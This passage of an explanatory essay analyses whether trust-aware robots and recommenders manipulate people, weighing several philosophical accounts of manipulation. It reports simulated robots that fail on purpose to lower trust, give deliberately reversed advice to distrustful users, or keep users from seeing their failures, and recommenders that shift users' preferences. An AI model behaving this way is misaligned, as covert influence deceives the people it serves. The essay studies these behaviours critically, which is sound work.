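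Whether trust is delicate is also debatable. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system for recommending articles. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Trust that grows because a robot arm keeps lifting things safely looks more like loyalty. Trust in the arm's ability is also easier to judge than a political opinion, because we can compare it with how often the arm succeeds.

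A system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. In the article test, the method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, and it didn't noticeably hurt the recommendations. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, because the simulated users always grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad.

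The table gives no such guarantee. An arm that is good with bottles and bad with glasses could cause overtrust just by lifting bottles, without planning to. The constant-trust robot would not account for this, because its planner assumes that its actions don't affect trust.

### Changing beliefs and changing preferences

Much of the worry about control incentives comes from systems that can change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender that aims for long-term engagement can gain by moving users towards the easier ones.

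This makes it unclear which policy is best. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined system that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob as he is now would score each showing at −100, and the converted Bob would score it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, it will convert him as soon as it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 0 he would give for being left alone. But no policy is best by both sets of scores, so someone has to decide whether to judge policies by the current Bob's scores or the converted Bob's.

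In Chen and colleagues' model, a person's scores for different outcomes never change, and trust affects only how likely they think the robot is to succeed. A nervous person and a confident one agree about how bad it would be for the arm to break the glass, but the nervous person thinks it is more likely to happen.

In the model, the robot changes a person's belief but not their preferences, and a belief about a gripper can be right or wrong. If the arm never drops glasses, someone whose confidence rises from 60 to 90 per cent has moved closer to the truth. Bob's new taste in videos can't be checked against a success rate in this way. This difference counts in the trust-POMDP's favour, but only if the arm is reliable. If it dropped half the glasses, the same rise in confidence would be a mistake.

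Beliefs and preferences may not be so easy to separate in real people. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues groups preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state" because all of them can affect how a person judges what a system does. Someone who has a robot clear the table every night might come to dislike doing it themselves, or might miss it. Either would be a change of preference, and the score of 0 for an intervention would no longer fit. Chen and colleagues' tests covered only five objects per person, so they don't show whether such changes happen.

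The same paper compares eight ways of defining a good policy for people whose evaluations change. Each one either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it sometimes allows the system to do nothing. One of the cautious definitions accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction under every set of scores the person could come to have. In the table-clearing task, inaction would leave the person to clear everything, for 0 points. An arm that never drops anything can't score below 0, so it passes at every level of trust. An arm that breaks most glasses could fail, and so could a capable arm if the person enjoyed clearing the table and would score their own work higher than the robot's.

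### Rewarding trust directly

A robot that plans far enough ahead already has some incentive to protect human trust, even without a direct reward for earning it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a recommender that considers only the next click chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because users who stop trusting the recommendations will be less satisfied later. Trust influences the second recommender's choices only because it affects later rewards. Rewarding a robot directly for trust would give it an incentive to earn trust even when that did nothing for the task.

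Chen and colleagues tried this in a simulation where the arm had a 90 per cent chance of failing with the glass and could fail on purpose with any object. They compared a policy that maximised the team reward with one that maximised trust. The trust-maximising robot went for the glass first. People trusted the robot least at the start, so they were most likely to take the glass themselves and not see the robot fail. If they let it try and it broke the glass, trust would fall less than it would later, because in the learned model a failure reduces trust more when trust is high.

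Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the trust-maximising robot averaged −1.65 points and the reward-maximising robot averaged −1.36. The 0.29-point difference is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) but modest. Both teams did worse than a person clearing the table alone, who would have scored 0, because neither robot could choose to leave the glass for the person. Still, the result shows that trust is a flawed target, because a robot can earn the same reward by doing the job well or by keeping people from seeing that it does the job badly.

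A reward for trust can also prevent a worse policy. In Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, a simulated person and robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first, then recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. Gear takes time, but going in without it is dangerous if there is a threat. With the weights Guo and colleagues chose, the costs are:

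| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The gear is worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above about 47 per cent. The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust, which runs from 0 to 1. Trust rises when the advice is right and falls about twice as fast when it is wrong.

Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what people do when they don't follow a robot's advice. In the disuse model, they ignore the robot and use their own judgement, based on a less accurate intelligence report. In the reverse-psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

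Suppose that trust is 0.33, the scan points to a threat, and the robot expects reverse psychology. The person will wear the gear one time in three if the robot recommends it, and two times in three if the robot advises against it. The robot therefore advises against the gear to get the person to wear it. When the threat turns up, the advice looks wrong and trust drops to about 0.29, so the person becomes more likely to do the opposite next time. In this model, a person who almost never believes the robot is about as useful to it as one who almost always does. When trust is near the middle, the robot tends to push it down, since bad advice lowers trust faster than good advice raises it.

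With the disuse model, the robot did not do this. A person who distrusts the robot relies on worse information than the robot has, so the robot does better when people trust it.

Guo and colleagues discouraged the reversed advice by adding a bonus for each recommendation that proved right and so raised trust. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site and shrinks to almost nothing by the fifteenth. With the bonus, the robot gave its true advice in most situations when it had several sites left to search. At the last site it would still reverse its advice to a distrustful person, because trust could not help it at any later site.

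The bonus reduced team reward more when trust started low. With an accurate robot, an initial trust of 0.33 and people who really did use reverse psychology, the bonus lowered the average team reward over 10,000 runs from −768 to −833 and raised average final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. Since 0.35 is barely above the starting level, the bonus mostly stopped trust from falling. When trust started at 0.67, team reward went from −798 to −801 with the bonus, a difference that could be chance, and final trust rose from 0.60 to 0.63.

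Those figures assume that the robot is right about how people behave. The results for low initial trust look different when it can be wrong:

| Robot's assumption and reward | Person does the opposite | Person uses own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology, task reward only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology, with trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse, task reward only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

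If people use their own judgement, the bonus helps the team by 46 points, because it limits the harm done by a false assumption. Dropping the assumption helps by 98 points and leaves people with more trust than the bonus does. Which row is best therefore depends on how people respond to a robot they distrust, and Guo and colleagues did not test any people. They cite research on reverse psychology between humans, but that is weak support for a model in which everyone who rejects a robot's advice does the opposite.

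Neither experiment supports rewarding trust regardless of whether the robot deserves it. A reward for calibrated trust would be closer to what designers want, since it would penalise overtrust as well as undertrust. But it would need a good estimate of the robot's ability, and a robot that overestimated how well it could grip objects would earn the reward by persuading people to overestimate it too.

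### Influence that nobody programmed

Chen and colleagues write that the robot's behaviours "emerge automatically from the trust-POMDP model, without explicit manual robot programming". Nobody wrote a rule for the robot to use bottles to build trust, or to drop them when people trusted it too much. One could therefore argue that the influence is nobody's doing, and that the robot simply found the best way to clear a table.

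The argument leaves out how much the designers had to decide before the planner could find anything. Chen and colleagues put trust in the model, let the robot's actions change it and, as they acknowledge, specified the reward by hand. The deliberate fumbling also required them to make the robot likely to break the glass, add failing on purpose to its possible actions, and cut the reward for lifting a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, which reduced the loss from dropping one. Guo and colleagues' robot reversed its advice because they had programmed it to expect reverse psychology, and the behaviour stopped when they changed that one assumption.

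Designers can't foresee everything a planner will do, and it would be unfair to treat every surprise as intended. But they can often run the planner before anyone meets the robot, which is how both of these groups found the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues (2022) ask companies that run recommender systems to do the same, arguing that whoever chooses a recommender is implicitly choosing how it will influence its users. They propose predicting how users' preferences would change under a new system and comparing this with the change under random recommendations. Robot designers could similarly compare the trust a robot produces with the trust it would produce by taking objects in a random order. A large difference would need explaining, though it would not prove that anything was wrong.

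This is harder when a system learns from experience and its model contains nothing labelled "trust". If trusting users bring in more reward over time, training can still favour actions that raise trust, and the designers may not notice. Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that leaving people's changeable attitudes out of the model doesn't solve the problem, because the system will affect those attitudes anyway. The designers of a myopic arm that reaches for the glass first have also chosen what people will see and when, even if they never thought about trust.

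## What manipulation is, and how rival accounts judge the case

Whether a robot with an incentive to raise someone's trust is being manipulative depends on how it raises that trust. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation, but most place it somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable choice.

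*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to do something but has failed to convince her with reasons. He might now charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to find anything they all share. Noggle also separates the definition of manipulation from the question of when it is wrong, so someone could conclude that the wine-glass robot manipulates people and that it should continue to do so.

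### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. People who are manipulated don't fully understand why they acted as they did, whereas people who give in to persuasion or coercion know what is influencing them. Even someone held at gunpoint, for example, understands why they are obeying.

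Two examples show how important awareness is to Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation. In the first, you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends keep putting the finest ones in front of you until you give in. Susser and colleagues argue that this is not manipulation, because you knew what your friends were doing while you decided. In the second, different friends know that you worry about your weight, and they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You decide not to drink, and you agree that this is the better choice. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, because your friends secretly steered your decision.

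Like the articles, the able robot's bottles give the person real information and lead to a choice that is good for them, without the person knowing about the plan. So on this account the able robot manipulates the person, though it would not if it announced its plan before lifting the first bottle.

That verdict depends on what has to be hidden for an act to count as manipulation. The person at the table sees everything the arm does and knows it is there to clear the table, but doesn't know why it starts with the bottles. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulation by language models, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. The able robot arguably falls outside this definition, because it hides its method but not its objective. The definition does cover the robot that aims to get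 the glass into the dishwasher, since the person doesn't know that this is its objective.

A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), describes the covert influence as one that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Expecting more from a machine after seeing it succeed is hardly a weakness, but giving early successes too much credit is closer to one. Chen and colleagues' revised planner exploited that tendency by moving the can earlier in the sequence. So if manipulation has to exploit a weakness, the revised planner is a clearer case than the original.

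The robot has to start with something, but that doesn't excuse what it chooses to start with. Some people make a similar argument to defend nudges, which are subtle influences meant to help others choose better. They argue that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so deliberately choosing the healthy food is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a man is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. He uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, and the fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse what he did.

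Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, accepts that manipulation is often hidden but denies that it must be. His main counterexample is the guilt trip, whose victim often knows what is going on. Hidden influence also isn't always manipulation. A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse is not manipulating them.

Susser and colleagues could treat the guilt trip as they treat the martinis, by saying that someone who knowingly gives in has either acted on a bad reason or been coerced by pressure they couldn't resist. But most people would still say that the guilt-tripper manipulated that person. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls the view that manipulation is hidden influence the most influential in the field, but treats covertness only as a good proxy for manipulation, and one that can backfire.

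Klenk acknowledges the appeal of defining manipulation by its secrecy. If someone willingly goes along with an influence they can see, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if they go along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion. Requiring secrecy distinguishes manipulation from both cases. He also points out that Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if it stays hidden. The same robot with the same policy would therefore manipulate someone who thinks nothing of the order, but not a roboticist who guesses why the glass comes last.

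### Interfering with reasons

Other definitions describe manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning. In the simplest version, manipulation bypasses reasoning, as a subliminal message would if it could make people buy a drink without thinking. Few real influences are that powerful, and none of Irving's tactics is. None of the five robots would count as manipulative either, because people at the table watch the arm and think about what they see.

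A definition of manipulation that includes every non-rational influence is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for an interview. One smart outfit is little evidence of what someone is like from day to day, but it would be odd to call wearing it manipulation. The bottles are a similar case. The arm really does lift them, but it lifts them first because of the impression this makes, and lifting them is limited evidence of how well it will handle the glass.

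More recent definitions fall somewhere in between. The encyclopedia quotes Moti Gorin, who wrote in 2018 that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons", even if the person's ability to reason is intact. Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and get them to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason.

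The trust-POMDP does better by these definitions than one might expect, because its influence tracks reasons in a limited way. It uses the bottles to build trust only when the person has good reason to let it take the glass. In simulation, it did not try to build trust in an arm that would probably drop the glass.

The encyclopedia notes that all such definitions face a difficulty because there are several kinds of reasons. Someone who thinks the arm has a 60 per cent chance of moving the glass without dropping it should, by their own estimate, step in. But this arm never drops anything, so they would do better not to. If watching it move the bottles raises their confidence to 90 per cent, they will hold back, which is what the facts support.

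Suppose, though, that three bottles justify only 65 per cent confidence. At that level of confidence, letting the arm try would still lose 1.2 points on average, so the person would be making the right choice on too little evidence. By Renzo's definition, this could be manipulation if someone intended it. The trust-POMDP can't intend it or take care to avoid it, because its model doesn't represent how much confidence the evidence justifies.

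### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. In 1996 Noggle proposed a definition of manipulation that fits Iago well. In Noggle's view, beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. For example, beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals.

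By this standard, the able robot does not manipulate anyone. It gives the person more confidence in the arm, and because that confidence is warranted, their belief moves closer to its ideal. The person might also come to believe, mistakenly, that the arm means well by them, but the planner is not designed to cause that belief.

Susser and colleagues give two counterexamples to this definition. In one, the friends with the martinis make you want something you shouldn't have, but they don't manipulate you. In the other, the friends with the articles manipulate you even though they improve your decision. Anyone who agrees about the articles should hesitate to conclude that the able robot isn't manipulative just because people end up with more accurate beliefs.

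Nagging is also a problem for this definition, because someone can give in to it without any false belief or misplaced emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle widened his account to cover mistakes in general, including acting against your own better judgement, which he thinks people do when they give in to manipulative pressure. He concedes in his encyclopedia entry that this may not convince everyone, and cites a critical discussion by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. The change makes no difference to the case of the able robot, because the robot doesn't pressure anyone and letting it lift the glass isn't a mistake.

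Supporters of this approach disagree about whose standards to apply. Noggle's 1996 account judges influence by what the influencer believes the ideals are. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards this account as the most significant attempt to clarify manipulation. Anne Barnhill (2014) does not let the influencer's beliefs determine the ideals, and she adds that the person must fall short of them in ways that are typically, or in this situation probably, against their interests.

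Noggle's and Barnhill's accounts differ on a robot that handles glasses badly if its designers honestly overestimated its grip. The designers thought people were right to become more confident in the robot, so by Noggle's standard they manipulated nobody. Barnhill's definition would still count the influence as manipulation, because it left people with a false belief that could lead to a broken glass.

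### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk himself holds that manipulation is careless influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, manipulators use a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons for people to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. Irving wants Tonya to feel guilty because guilt will get her to do what he wants. He doesn't care whether she has anything to feel guilty about, so on this view he is manipulating her even if she sees what he is doing. Claudia Mills similarly wrote in 1995 that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one.

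This is a fair description of how the trust-POMDP treats the bottles. If the arm could also play a cheerful tune, the designers would measure how the tune changed people's trust, just as they did for each object, and the planner would play it whenever that led to more points than moving another bottle. The planner can't represent the fact that moving a bottle gives people some evidence about the gripper and playing a tune gives them none. It selects actions by their results, regardless of whether they give the person a good reason to change their mind.

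Designers can make up for this by allowing only actions that give people relevant evidence. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the task imposed this limit because the arm was only there to lift things. The trust-building strategy would be harder to defend in a robot that could also use jokes, flattery or a friendly voice.

Klenk's definition may be too broad, though. It could count wearing a suit to a job interview as manipulation, since few people who do so consider whether the suit reveals a reason to hire them.

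### The five robots compared

The table uses Renzo's definition for interference with reasons, and both Noggle's 1996 definition and Barnhill's for faulty beliefs. "If deliberate" means yes only if the designers, or the robot if it can intend anything, meant to mislead the person.

| Robot | Hidden influence | Interference with reasons | Faulty beliefs | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, moves bottles first | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes, unless the designers took care |
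| Able, announces its plan | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Unreliable, moves bottles first | Yes | If deliberate | Barnhill: yes. Noggle: if deliberate | Yes |
| Drops bottles on purpose | Yes | Yes | Noggle: yes. Barnhill: arguable | Yes |
| Has different aims | Yes | If deliberate | Barnhill: yes. Noggle: if deliberate | Yes |

The fumbling robot gets the person to do the right thing, which is to take the glass themselves, but they do it because they falsely believe the arm can't even manage a bottle. For Renzo, getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason is enough to count as manipulation. Barnhill's definition is harder to apply because the false belief may serve the person only in part. It protects their glass, but it may also leave them carrying bottles that the arm could have carried.

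When the robot's aims differ from the person's, the person may still get an accurate idea of its grip from the bottles. Their mistake is to trust more broadly that the arm will help them get what they want. A company that builds this trust knowing the dishwasher will ruin the glass is deliberately misleading people. If the company never thought about this, it is careless, and Klenk's definition of manipulation covers carelessness.

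A robot that announces its plan is no longer hiding it, but its influence may still be careless. Explaining why it is starting with the bottles does not show that bottles are a good test of how it will handle a glass. If the planner would have made any announcement that raised trust by the same amount, Klenk's definition could still apply. But the person can now at least ask whether the robot's handling of the bottles is evidence of how it will handle the glass.

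The definitions lead to different verdicts on the able robot because they use different criteria. Susser and colleagues and Klenk judge influence by how it works, and here it works through a plan the person can't see, made by a planner that doesn't weigh reasons. Noggle and Barnhill judge influence by the beliefs and feelings it is meant to produce, and here the person ends up better informed.

The question of whether this case is manipulation may have no yes-or-no answer. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that no set of conditions defines manipulation and that influences only resemble the clear cases to varying degrees. He thinks they are connected by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The trust-POMDP comes close to doing this literally, because it represents the person's trust with a formula and calculates which action will produce the most useful response.

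According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen's list of relevant features also includes getting into people's heads, exploiting their vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects. The able robot models a person's attitude in order to change it, and doesn't tell the person. But it exploits no obvious vulnerability, and most people would be glad to have the robot carry the glass. That makes it a mild case of manipulation, while the fumbling robot is much closer to a clear case.

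Others are willing to do without a precise definition for practical purposes. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition would be enough for the law. Barnhill wrote in 2022 that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that bothers people and then asking whether it really is a problem. The able robot's influence has two such features. The robot doesn't explain itself, and its planner would use a bad reason as readily as a good one.

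### Whether a machine can manipulate

Several of these definitions require the manipulator to intend something, and it is not obvious that a robot arm can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whichever ones make people buy more. It could easily end up using tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation needs an intending agent, so the algorithm's tricks are something else. Another is that manipulation does not require intention.

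Even between people, it is unclear how much intention manipulation requires. Kate Manne (2014) describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty and seem to be a manipulative attempt to do so, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron (2014) argues that it is enough to aim at getting what you want from someone and be reckless about how you get it. These arguments show at most that manipulators can be unaware of their intentions. Joan still has motives, and it is doubtful that a robot arm has any.

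The encyclopedia cites "Manipulative Machines" (2022), by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, for the compromise that manipulation in the fullest sense requires intent but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm (2022) prefers to call such influences "manipulation-like". Klenk's account needs no compromise, since a machine can fail to take reasons into account without intending anything, and most machines probably can't take reasons into account at all.

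Intention can also be defined so that a machine can have it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. They also discuss a test that Ashton based on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it has alternative actions, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result.

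The trust-POMDP meets these conditions for one result, that the person lets it take the glass. It could have reached for the glass earlier, it can observe whether the person intervenes, its model predicts that more people will let it take the glass if it waits, and it is rewarded when they do. It is less clear whether it meets the conditions for raising trust, because it never observes trust and learns very little about it from the bottles. One could say that it intends the person not to intervene and treats trust as the expected means. The myopic robot also predicts that people may let it take the glass, but its model doesn't connect this with its earlier actions, so it can't have intended those actions to bring it about.

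The Cardiff University blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* sets a weaker condition and considers any social influence that is not accidental. The trust-POMDP's influence on trust certainly meets this condition, but the myopic robot's influence is accidental, at least from the planner's side.

Another option is to hold the designers responsible. The encyclopedia suggests that an algorithm might count as manipulative simply because its designer took too little care to prevent it from manipulating people. The link to the designers is stronger for the wine-glass robot, because they knew how it would influence people and chose to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, even when the systems act unpredictably.

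The blame is harder to place when nobody foresees the influence. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, a philosophical chapter, focuses on the person affected. It separates manipulative from manipulated behaviour, and argues that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. Technology can make injustices possible, so it can manipulate people with or without intent. With the able robot, someone would then have to identify the injustice that led the person to stay put. Keeping them uninformed might be a small injustice. Getting them to hand over a glass that the dishwasher will ruin is a much better candidate.

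### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions that definitions of AI manipulation can draw on and explain what is difficult about each, but they do not settle on a single definition.

The able robot has an incentive to raise people's trust, but this alone doesn't make it manipulative. A system might never act on an incentive, and a system that acts at random could, by an unlikely coincidence, do everything a manipulator does without having any incentive to.

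The able robot also scores high on *intent*, because the planner compares orders partly by their predicted effect on trust and picks the best. Intent is easier to establish for the trust-POMDP than for most systems because its model of the person can be read directly, whereas a language model's predictions about people are hard to access. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, or on how much of it manipulation requires.

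*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The able robot is fairly covert, because people can see its moves but not its reasons. How covert it is depends on how many people guess those reasons, which Chen and colleagues didn't ask about in their trust questionnaire. Asking is also difficult, because people tend to agree when a researcher suggests that something influenced them.

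Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. But the announcing robot could influence someone without persuading or coercing them. Someone might hear its plan, dislike it, and still trust the arm more after three bottles. They haven't assented to the influence, but nobody has coerced them, since they can stop the arm whenever they like.

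On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action *harms* someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Whether the able robot harms people therefore depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the myopic robot, it benefits them, since the team can expect more points. If the baseline is the person's initial state, any significant change in trust would count as harm, even a change for the better. Carroll and colleagues reject that baseline because people change all the time without being manipulated, and many of those changes are good.

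The able robot therefore has the incentive and the intent, is fairly covert, and does no harm that shows up in the team reward. Some researchers would call it manipulative because they propose counting all intentional influence as manipulation, regardless of harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would also cover software that orders maths exercises to help students learn, even though such software has to influence students to be useful.

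A definition from research on robots fits the case better. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, describes manipulation as influence that is not fully transparent or not fully aligned with the user's deliberation. The able robot would count as manipulative because it stays silent. But the guide mainly warns about robots that promote their makers' interests, and in the wine glass case, nobody profits at the person's expense.

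### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrong. Under such a definition, nobody could call the robot manipulative without first showing that it did something wrong. Allen Wood (2014) argues that moral arguments go better when words like "manipulation" refer to facts about a situation, which can then give us reasons to approve or condemn it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the idea that manipulation is always wrong by making Tonya a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving an FBI interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Few people would say that he should have let the bomb explode. One could still hold that manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but that other considerations sometimes outweigh this. On that view, Irving was justified, but he should have used an honest method if one would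 have worked. Baron thinks even this view is too strict in some settings. A feint in a football match, for example, is a trick, but it isn't wrong at all.

Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming a person's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more easily. On his view, one could accept that the able robot manipulates people a little and still not object.

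Whether the robot's behavior is objectionable depends on what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. If the reason is harm, there is little to object to in the able robot's behavior. But most people think that manipulating someone for their own good can still be wrong, so harm is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many philosophers appeal instead to autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own choices. Sarah Buss (2005) replies that manipulation usually leaves the choice with the person, as it does at the table, where the person can stop the arm at any point. Defenders of the autonomy account can answer that choosing for yourself also requires knowing what is shaping your choice.

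The robot is harder to defend on Renzo's account. He argues that manipulators use a person's own ability to reason and act as a means to their ends, even when the end is the person's own good. The trust-POMDP's plan works only because the person watches, learns and decides. But if using people's judgement like this were enough to make an act wrong, ordinary teaching would be wrong too. Renzo objects to using someone's judgement in order to make it go wrong, whereas the able robot helps the person judge it correctly.

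Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some independent right, never just because it is manipulation. On this view, anyone who objects to the able robot would need to name the right it violates. The most plausible one is a right to know why a machine is behaving as it does around you.

If the robot's silence about its plan is even slightly wrong, the designers have a reason to prefer a robot that announces its plan, provided it works about as well. Chen and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it would, because people might give the robot's success with the bottles less weight if they knew it was moving them first to build trust.

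## Whether the robot's successes and failures are honest evidence

The able robot lifts three bottles in plain view, and the person draws their own conclusion, much as an employer does from samples of an applicant's work. Someone could defend the robot on the grounds that it only shows what it can do. But real samples can still prove little about the job, and the trust-POMDP selects the robot's samples for their effect on trust.

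### How much three bottles prove

What a person should learn from seeing the robot lift the bottles depends on how often a bad robot would have lifted them too. Suppose the person thinks there are two kinds of robot arm and considers them equally likely. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

| Chance of success | Capable robot | Clumsy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 99% | 95% |
| Wine glass | 95% | 30% |

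Before the robot moves, the person should put its chance of lifting the glass halfway between 95 and 30 per cent, at 0.625. A capable robot lifts three bottles in a row with probability 0.99³, or about 0.970, and a clumsy one with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a robot with three successes is capable is

0.970 / (0.970 + 0.857) ≈ 0.53

and its chance of lifting the glass is 0.53 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.30, or about 0.645. With the rewards that Chen and colleagues set, the person should let the robot try only if that chance is above 0.75, so they should still step in. The robot would have to lift 20 bottles without a drop to get them over the line.

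If the robot lifts, just once, an unbreakable goblet that is as hard to grip as the glass, the chance that it is capable rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 0.76, and its chance of lifting the glass rises to about 0.79. In this example, lifting one goblet is stronger evidence of capability than lifting 20 bottles, and dropping the goblet does no damage either.

The goblet is better evidence because the robot might well have dropped it. The person should expect a drop 37.5 per cent of the time, and a drop would cut the chance for the glass to about 0.34. Averaged over both outcomes, the chance is 0.625 × 0.794 + 0.375 × 0.343, which is 0.625 again. A person who weighs evidence by Bayes' rule can never expect in advance that it will move them one way on average, so a test that could raise their confidence a lot must also carry a real risk of lowering it. Three bottles carry little risk, since a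 person who has no idea which kind of robot it is should still expect it to lift them all about 91 per cent of the time.

The result depends on bottles being easy for almost any robot arm to lift. If clumsy robots lifted only 60 per cent of bottles, three successes would raise the chance of success with the glass to about 0.83, and the person would be right to stay put. Someone who knows nothing about grippers might reasonably assume a figure like that. They would be reasoning well from a false assumption, which the designers, who know how easy bottles are, could correct.

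### Right trust on weak evidence

Suppose the robot is capable, and after three bottles the person is 90 per cent sure it can lift the glass. The true figure is 95 per cent, so their trust is close to calibrated. But it isn't justified, because what they saw supports only 64.5 per cent.

One reply is that the designers know more than the person does, because they have tested the arm. They know that letting it take the glass is worth 12 × 0.95 − 9, or 2.4 points on average, while stepping in is worth 0. The person ends up with a true and useful belief, so objecting to how they got it may seem fussy. Most of us believe that lifts and aeroplanes are safe on the word of people who have seen test results we haven't.

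Unlike the robot at the table, though, those people make a claim, so we can hold them to it or ask how they know. A clumsy robot would also give the same display as this one 86 per cent of the time. Each time someone let a clumsy robot take the glass, the team would lose 5.4 points on average. With even odds of meeting either kind of robot, a person who always let it take the glass after three bottles would lose about 1.3 points per glass. If they did so only after seeing the robot lift the goblet, they would gain about 0.5. Trusting a robot because of three bottles is therefore a bad habit, even though it works with this robot.

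Supporters of the trust-POMDP can answer that it left the glass until last only when the arm was reliable, and sent an unreliable arm straight to the glass. Someone who understood the planner could therefore learn more from the order in which the robot lifted the objects than from seeing it lift them, because if it left the glass until last, its designers probably rated its grip highly. People who don't know about the planner can't make this inference, and even those who do are relying on the designers' estimate of the grip. The inference also fails if the robot can fail on purpose, since Chen and colleagues' simulated arm then left the glass until last with trusting people too.

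### How trust carries over between tasks

A robot's success with bottles may impress real people less than it does in the example. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested how far trust in a robot at one task spreads to others. Their 32 participants watched a real household robot, which picked up objects and moved around a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality. Participants first sorted the tasks by kind and difficulty, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the robot to do three of them. After watching it succeed twice or fail twice at tasks from one group, they rated their trust in it on the same three tasks again.

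Trust spread mostly to similar tasks. After people watched the household robot attempt a task, their trust in it to do a similar task differed from their trust in it to do the watched task by an average of 0.28 points. For a different kind of task, the average gap was 1.78 points. Watching the robot still shifted people's ratings of dissimilar tasks by a small but statistically significant amount.

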